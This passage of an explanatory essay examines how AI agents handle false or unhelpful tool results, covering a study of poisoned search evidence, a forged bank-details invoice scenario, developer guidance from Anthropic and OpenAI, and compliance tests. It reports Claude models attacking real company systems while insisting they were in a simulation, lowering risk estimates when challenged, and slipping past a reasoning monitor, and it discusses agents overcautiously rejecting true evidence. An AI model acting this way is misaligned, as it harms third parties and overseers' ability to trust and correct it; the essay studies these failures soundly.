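If the agent rejects the letter and can't reach the supplier, it has to fall back on what it already had. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (June 2026), Zhang and colleagues measured how much this fallback matters by running the same agent with the same prompt and tools and changing only what the tools returned.

The agent answered questions by searching a small collection of encyclopedia pages, with up to eight steps per question. In one condition it received the evidence it asked for, in another it received paragraphs from other pages in the collection, and in a third it received none and had to answer from memory. The HotpotQA scores below are F1 scores, which measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, with 100 a perfect match. Scores are the percentage of correct answers for FEVER, a set of claims to verify, and GSM8K, a set of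 school mathematics problems for which the agent used a calculator.

| Questions | Model | True evidence | No evidence | Bad evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
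| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, scores were lower with bad evidence than with no evidence. GPT-4o could answer many of the questions from memory, but its score fell from 52.7 to 2.8 when its searches kept returning the wrong pages.

These low scores don't mean the agents believed falsehoods. The misplaced paragraphs were irrelevant rather than false, and GPT-4o averaged 7.81 of its eight steps, so it probably often ran out of steps while still searching. On FEVER, random guessing would have scored at least a third. The calculator test is closer to input poisoning because the researchers changed the numbers, shifting whole-number results by about 10%.

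Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B with more plausible evidence, returning only pages that were related to the question but lacked the facts needed to answer it. The model scored 9.5, higher than with unrelated paragraphs but less than half its score with no evidence. A better search tool raised the score with true evidence to 54.9, but the score with bad evidence stayed at 4.8.

The agent mostly recovered when later searches returned true evidence. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 when only its first search was forced onto a related but unhelpful page, compared with 44.8 when all its evidence was true. This is encouraging for an agent that meets one bad page among many good ones. However, in a separate comparison with a simpler measure of success, corrupting only the first search result caused a large share of the total damage to Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o was much more robust to a single bad result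 and failed mainly when the bad evidence continued.

### Rejecting bad data is only half the job

The scores can be used to estimate when an agent would do better without a tool. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of questions receive bad evidence throughout and the rest receive true evidence. If $T$, $N$ and $B$ are the agent's scores with true, no and bad evidence, using the tool is better on average as long as

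$$\pi < \frac{T-N}{T-B}$$

On HotpotQA, this limit is 93% for Llama-3.1-8B, 56% for Qwen2.5-7B and 21% for GPT-4o. Llama answered so few questions correctly without search that even a very unreliable search tool was worth using. GPT-4o answered many more correctly without search, so false results could make more of its answers wrong.

The same scores give an upper limit on how much a detector could help. If half the questions received bad evidence and a perfect detector removed all of it, GPT-4o's average score would rise by about 25 points, Qwen2.5-7B's by 9 and Llama's by 1.4.

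Zhang and colleagues tested a real filter that ran each search twice and compared the words in the two results. If the overlap was at least half, the agent received the result. Otherwise, it received a message that nothing had been found. When they corrupted 30%, 50% or 70% of results, the filter never let a corrupted one through. Even so, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by only 0.5, 3.6 and 5.9 points, respectively, and lowered Llama's by 1.7, 3.3 and 4.8 points.

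The filter also threw away true evidence. It accepted 51%, 23% and 8% of results at the three levels of corruption, close to the 49%, 25% and 9% expected if it accepted a result only when both copies were clean. In that case it would have rejected any clean result paired with a corrupted one, so at 70% corruption the agent probably lost about 70% of the true results.

Its perfect record depended on the corruption being different each time. Two matching copies of a poisoned web page would have passed.

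To see when rejecting evidence helped, Zhang and colleagues divided the questions by whether Qwen2.5-7B could answer them without evidence. With 70% corruption, the filter raised the success rate by 50 percentage points on the 60 questions the model could answer and lowered it by 5.4 points on the other 240. The decrease could be due to chance, and other ways of dividing the questions gave weaker results. The researchers treat the findings as suggestive because they didn't consistently meet a statistical standard set in advance.

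Warning the agent that its tools might be unreliable raised scores by 1.4 to 5.7 points. Agents that sounded doubtful were not more likely to recover, and for Qwen2.5-7B, more hedging in the first step was associated with failure.

The invoice agent has a reasonably good fallback because the company already has an account number for the supplier. If the supplier hasn't changed banks, paying that account is correct. If it has, the payment may bounce or go to an account the supplier no longer checks, which is inconvenient but much better than paying a thief. The company has no older number for a new supplier, so if the agent rejects the letter, it has no account to pay.

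### The cost of too much doubt

Suppose the company receives 20 letters announcing new bank details, one of them forged. Paying all 20 saves €3,800 in late fees on the genuine changes but loses €10,000 on the forgery. Refusing them all is the better of these two policies, as 95% confidence is below the 98% threshold, but it incurs the late fees and rejects 19 genuine requests to block one forgery. Checking each letter with a reliable €10 call would cost €200 in total and avoid both the late fees and the €10,000 loss.

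News of a new product or a change of government can be true and still conflict with what a model learned, because the model's training data ends before people start using it. An agent that rejects whatever conflicts with its memory will be wrong about the things it needed a search tool for. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this kind of mistake when it denied that OpenClaw was legitimate. Caution notices on true records had a similar effect on Claude Opus 5 in Bronder's colour-code task.

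Doubt is more useful when it leads the agent to look for evidence that would show whether the claim is true. If an unfamiliar page reports that a president has died, the agent can check other news sites. Many news organizations would certainly have reported the death, so finding no other reports would be strong evidence against the claim. But finding no other reports of a supplier's change of bank is almost no evidence against it, because nobody else would have reported it.

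### True evidence against a false premise

Agents can also reject true evidence because they started from a false premise. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been given exercises against fictional targets and told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The false information came from their instructions rather than from an attacker, and the tool results that contradicted it were accurate.

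Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. Over more than 1,800 actions, it mostly described what it saw as a simulation, and it often took signs of the real internet as evidence that the simulation was elaborate. Anthropic later showed the same tool returns, one at a time and without the rest of the task, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the task, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. It attributed 72% to the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

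Some gap is reasonable, because the separate copies hadn't been told they were in a simulation. Suppose a model is initially 99% sure it is in one, and each tool return is twice as likely if the internet is real as if it is simulated. After seven independent returns, the model should put the chance that the internet is real at about 56%. But if it assumes the simulation could imitate anything, each return has a likelihood ratio of 1 and no amount of evidence will change its estimate. One way to avoid this is to decide in advance what a simulation could not plausibly contain. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

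Mistaken belief does not fully explain the model's behavior. Anthropic reran the model from points in the incident after making it clearer that the systems were real. In reruns from one of these points, the share in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a tool result explicitly stated that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

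The action threshold applies here too. At one point, Anthropic asked the model how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5%. At 5%, continuing is justified only if the harm to a real target is less than 19 times the benefit of finishing the exercise. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% instead of stopping. When it had admitted some chance of harm and was then challenged, it went back to claiming certainty 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of the time.

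The model's tendency to continue what it was doing seems to have contributed. A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three turns since. An invoice agent halfway through forty payments might similarly be less likely to heed a warning it read several invoices earlier.

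Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept referring to a simulation. It now attributes them to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Language models did much of the grading in the new analysis, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 1% and 79% is too large for that to matter much.

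An internal research model did test whether the internet was real, but wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped its attack when it later realized the mistake, though reruns suggested that it stopped partly by luck. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

A second system that reads only an agent's reasoning can adopt the agent's false premise. Anthropic tested a monitor designed to catch reckless behaviour, but it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the test is weak evidence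 of what they would do if they were wrong.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to use good judgement about tool results, documents and search results. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, but should be sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites. Claude should treat any instructions in this material as information, not as commands.

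This is sensible general advice, but plausible false data gets past both parts of it. A slightly wrong number from a code executor gives no clear evidence of a fault. A forged letter in the company folder doesn't look like a low-quality website, so Claude could follow the guidance faithfully and still pay the thief.

Anthropic also warns against too much caution, such as excessive caveats and unnecessary check-ins during simple tasks. It says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

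The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* is more specific about actions. It says that when the source of instructions is unclear, the model should lean towards asking the user before doing anything potentially costly. One example is a company wiki page that an attacker has changed since the user last checked it. This rule covers instructions, so it doesn't clearly apply to a letter that only supplies a false account number.

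Another part of the document applies better to the letter. In it, OpenAI tells its models to consider how trustworthy the tool and the other party are, and to prefer actions that are easy to reverse. If a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. Before an irreversible step, it might make a backup or do a trial run. The user and the model should also agree on limits such as a maximum cost. OpenAI warns against asking users to confirm trivial actions, because they may start approving everything by habit. A company that wants its staff to read requests about new bank accounts carefully should therefore avoid sending them dozens of requests about routine payments.

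OpenAI also tells its models to act as if their side effects are real, even if they are probably in a simulation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. That would guard well against a model wrongly guessing that it is in a simulation. It might not have prevented incidents like Anthropic's, where the prompts described a simulation. Ranking information by source has the same weakness, since it usually puts the system's own instructions at the top.

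In August 2026, OpenAI revised the document to clarify how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

### Do models follow these rules?

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents the results of OpenAI's test of compliance with its Model Spec. The test used 596 prompts covering 225 points in the document. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

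| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Newer models generally did better, although part of the improvement may reflect changes to the document since OpenAI trained the older models. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such situations occur.

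The test is also weak evidence about poisoned inputs because it uses simple, everyday conversations and leaves out adversarial prompts and agentic settings, which OpenAI measures internally. A model can score well on it and still readily accept false data. In Yang and colleagues' search test, GPT-5.4 repeated the plausible false answer 52.0% of the time.
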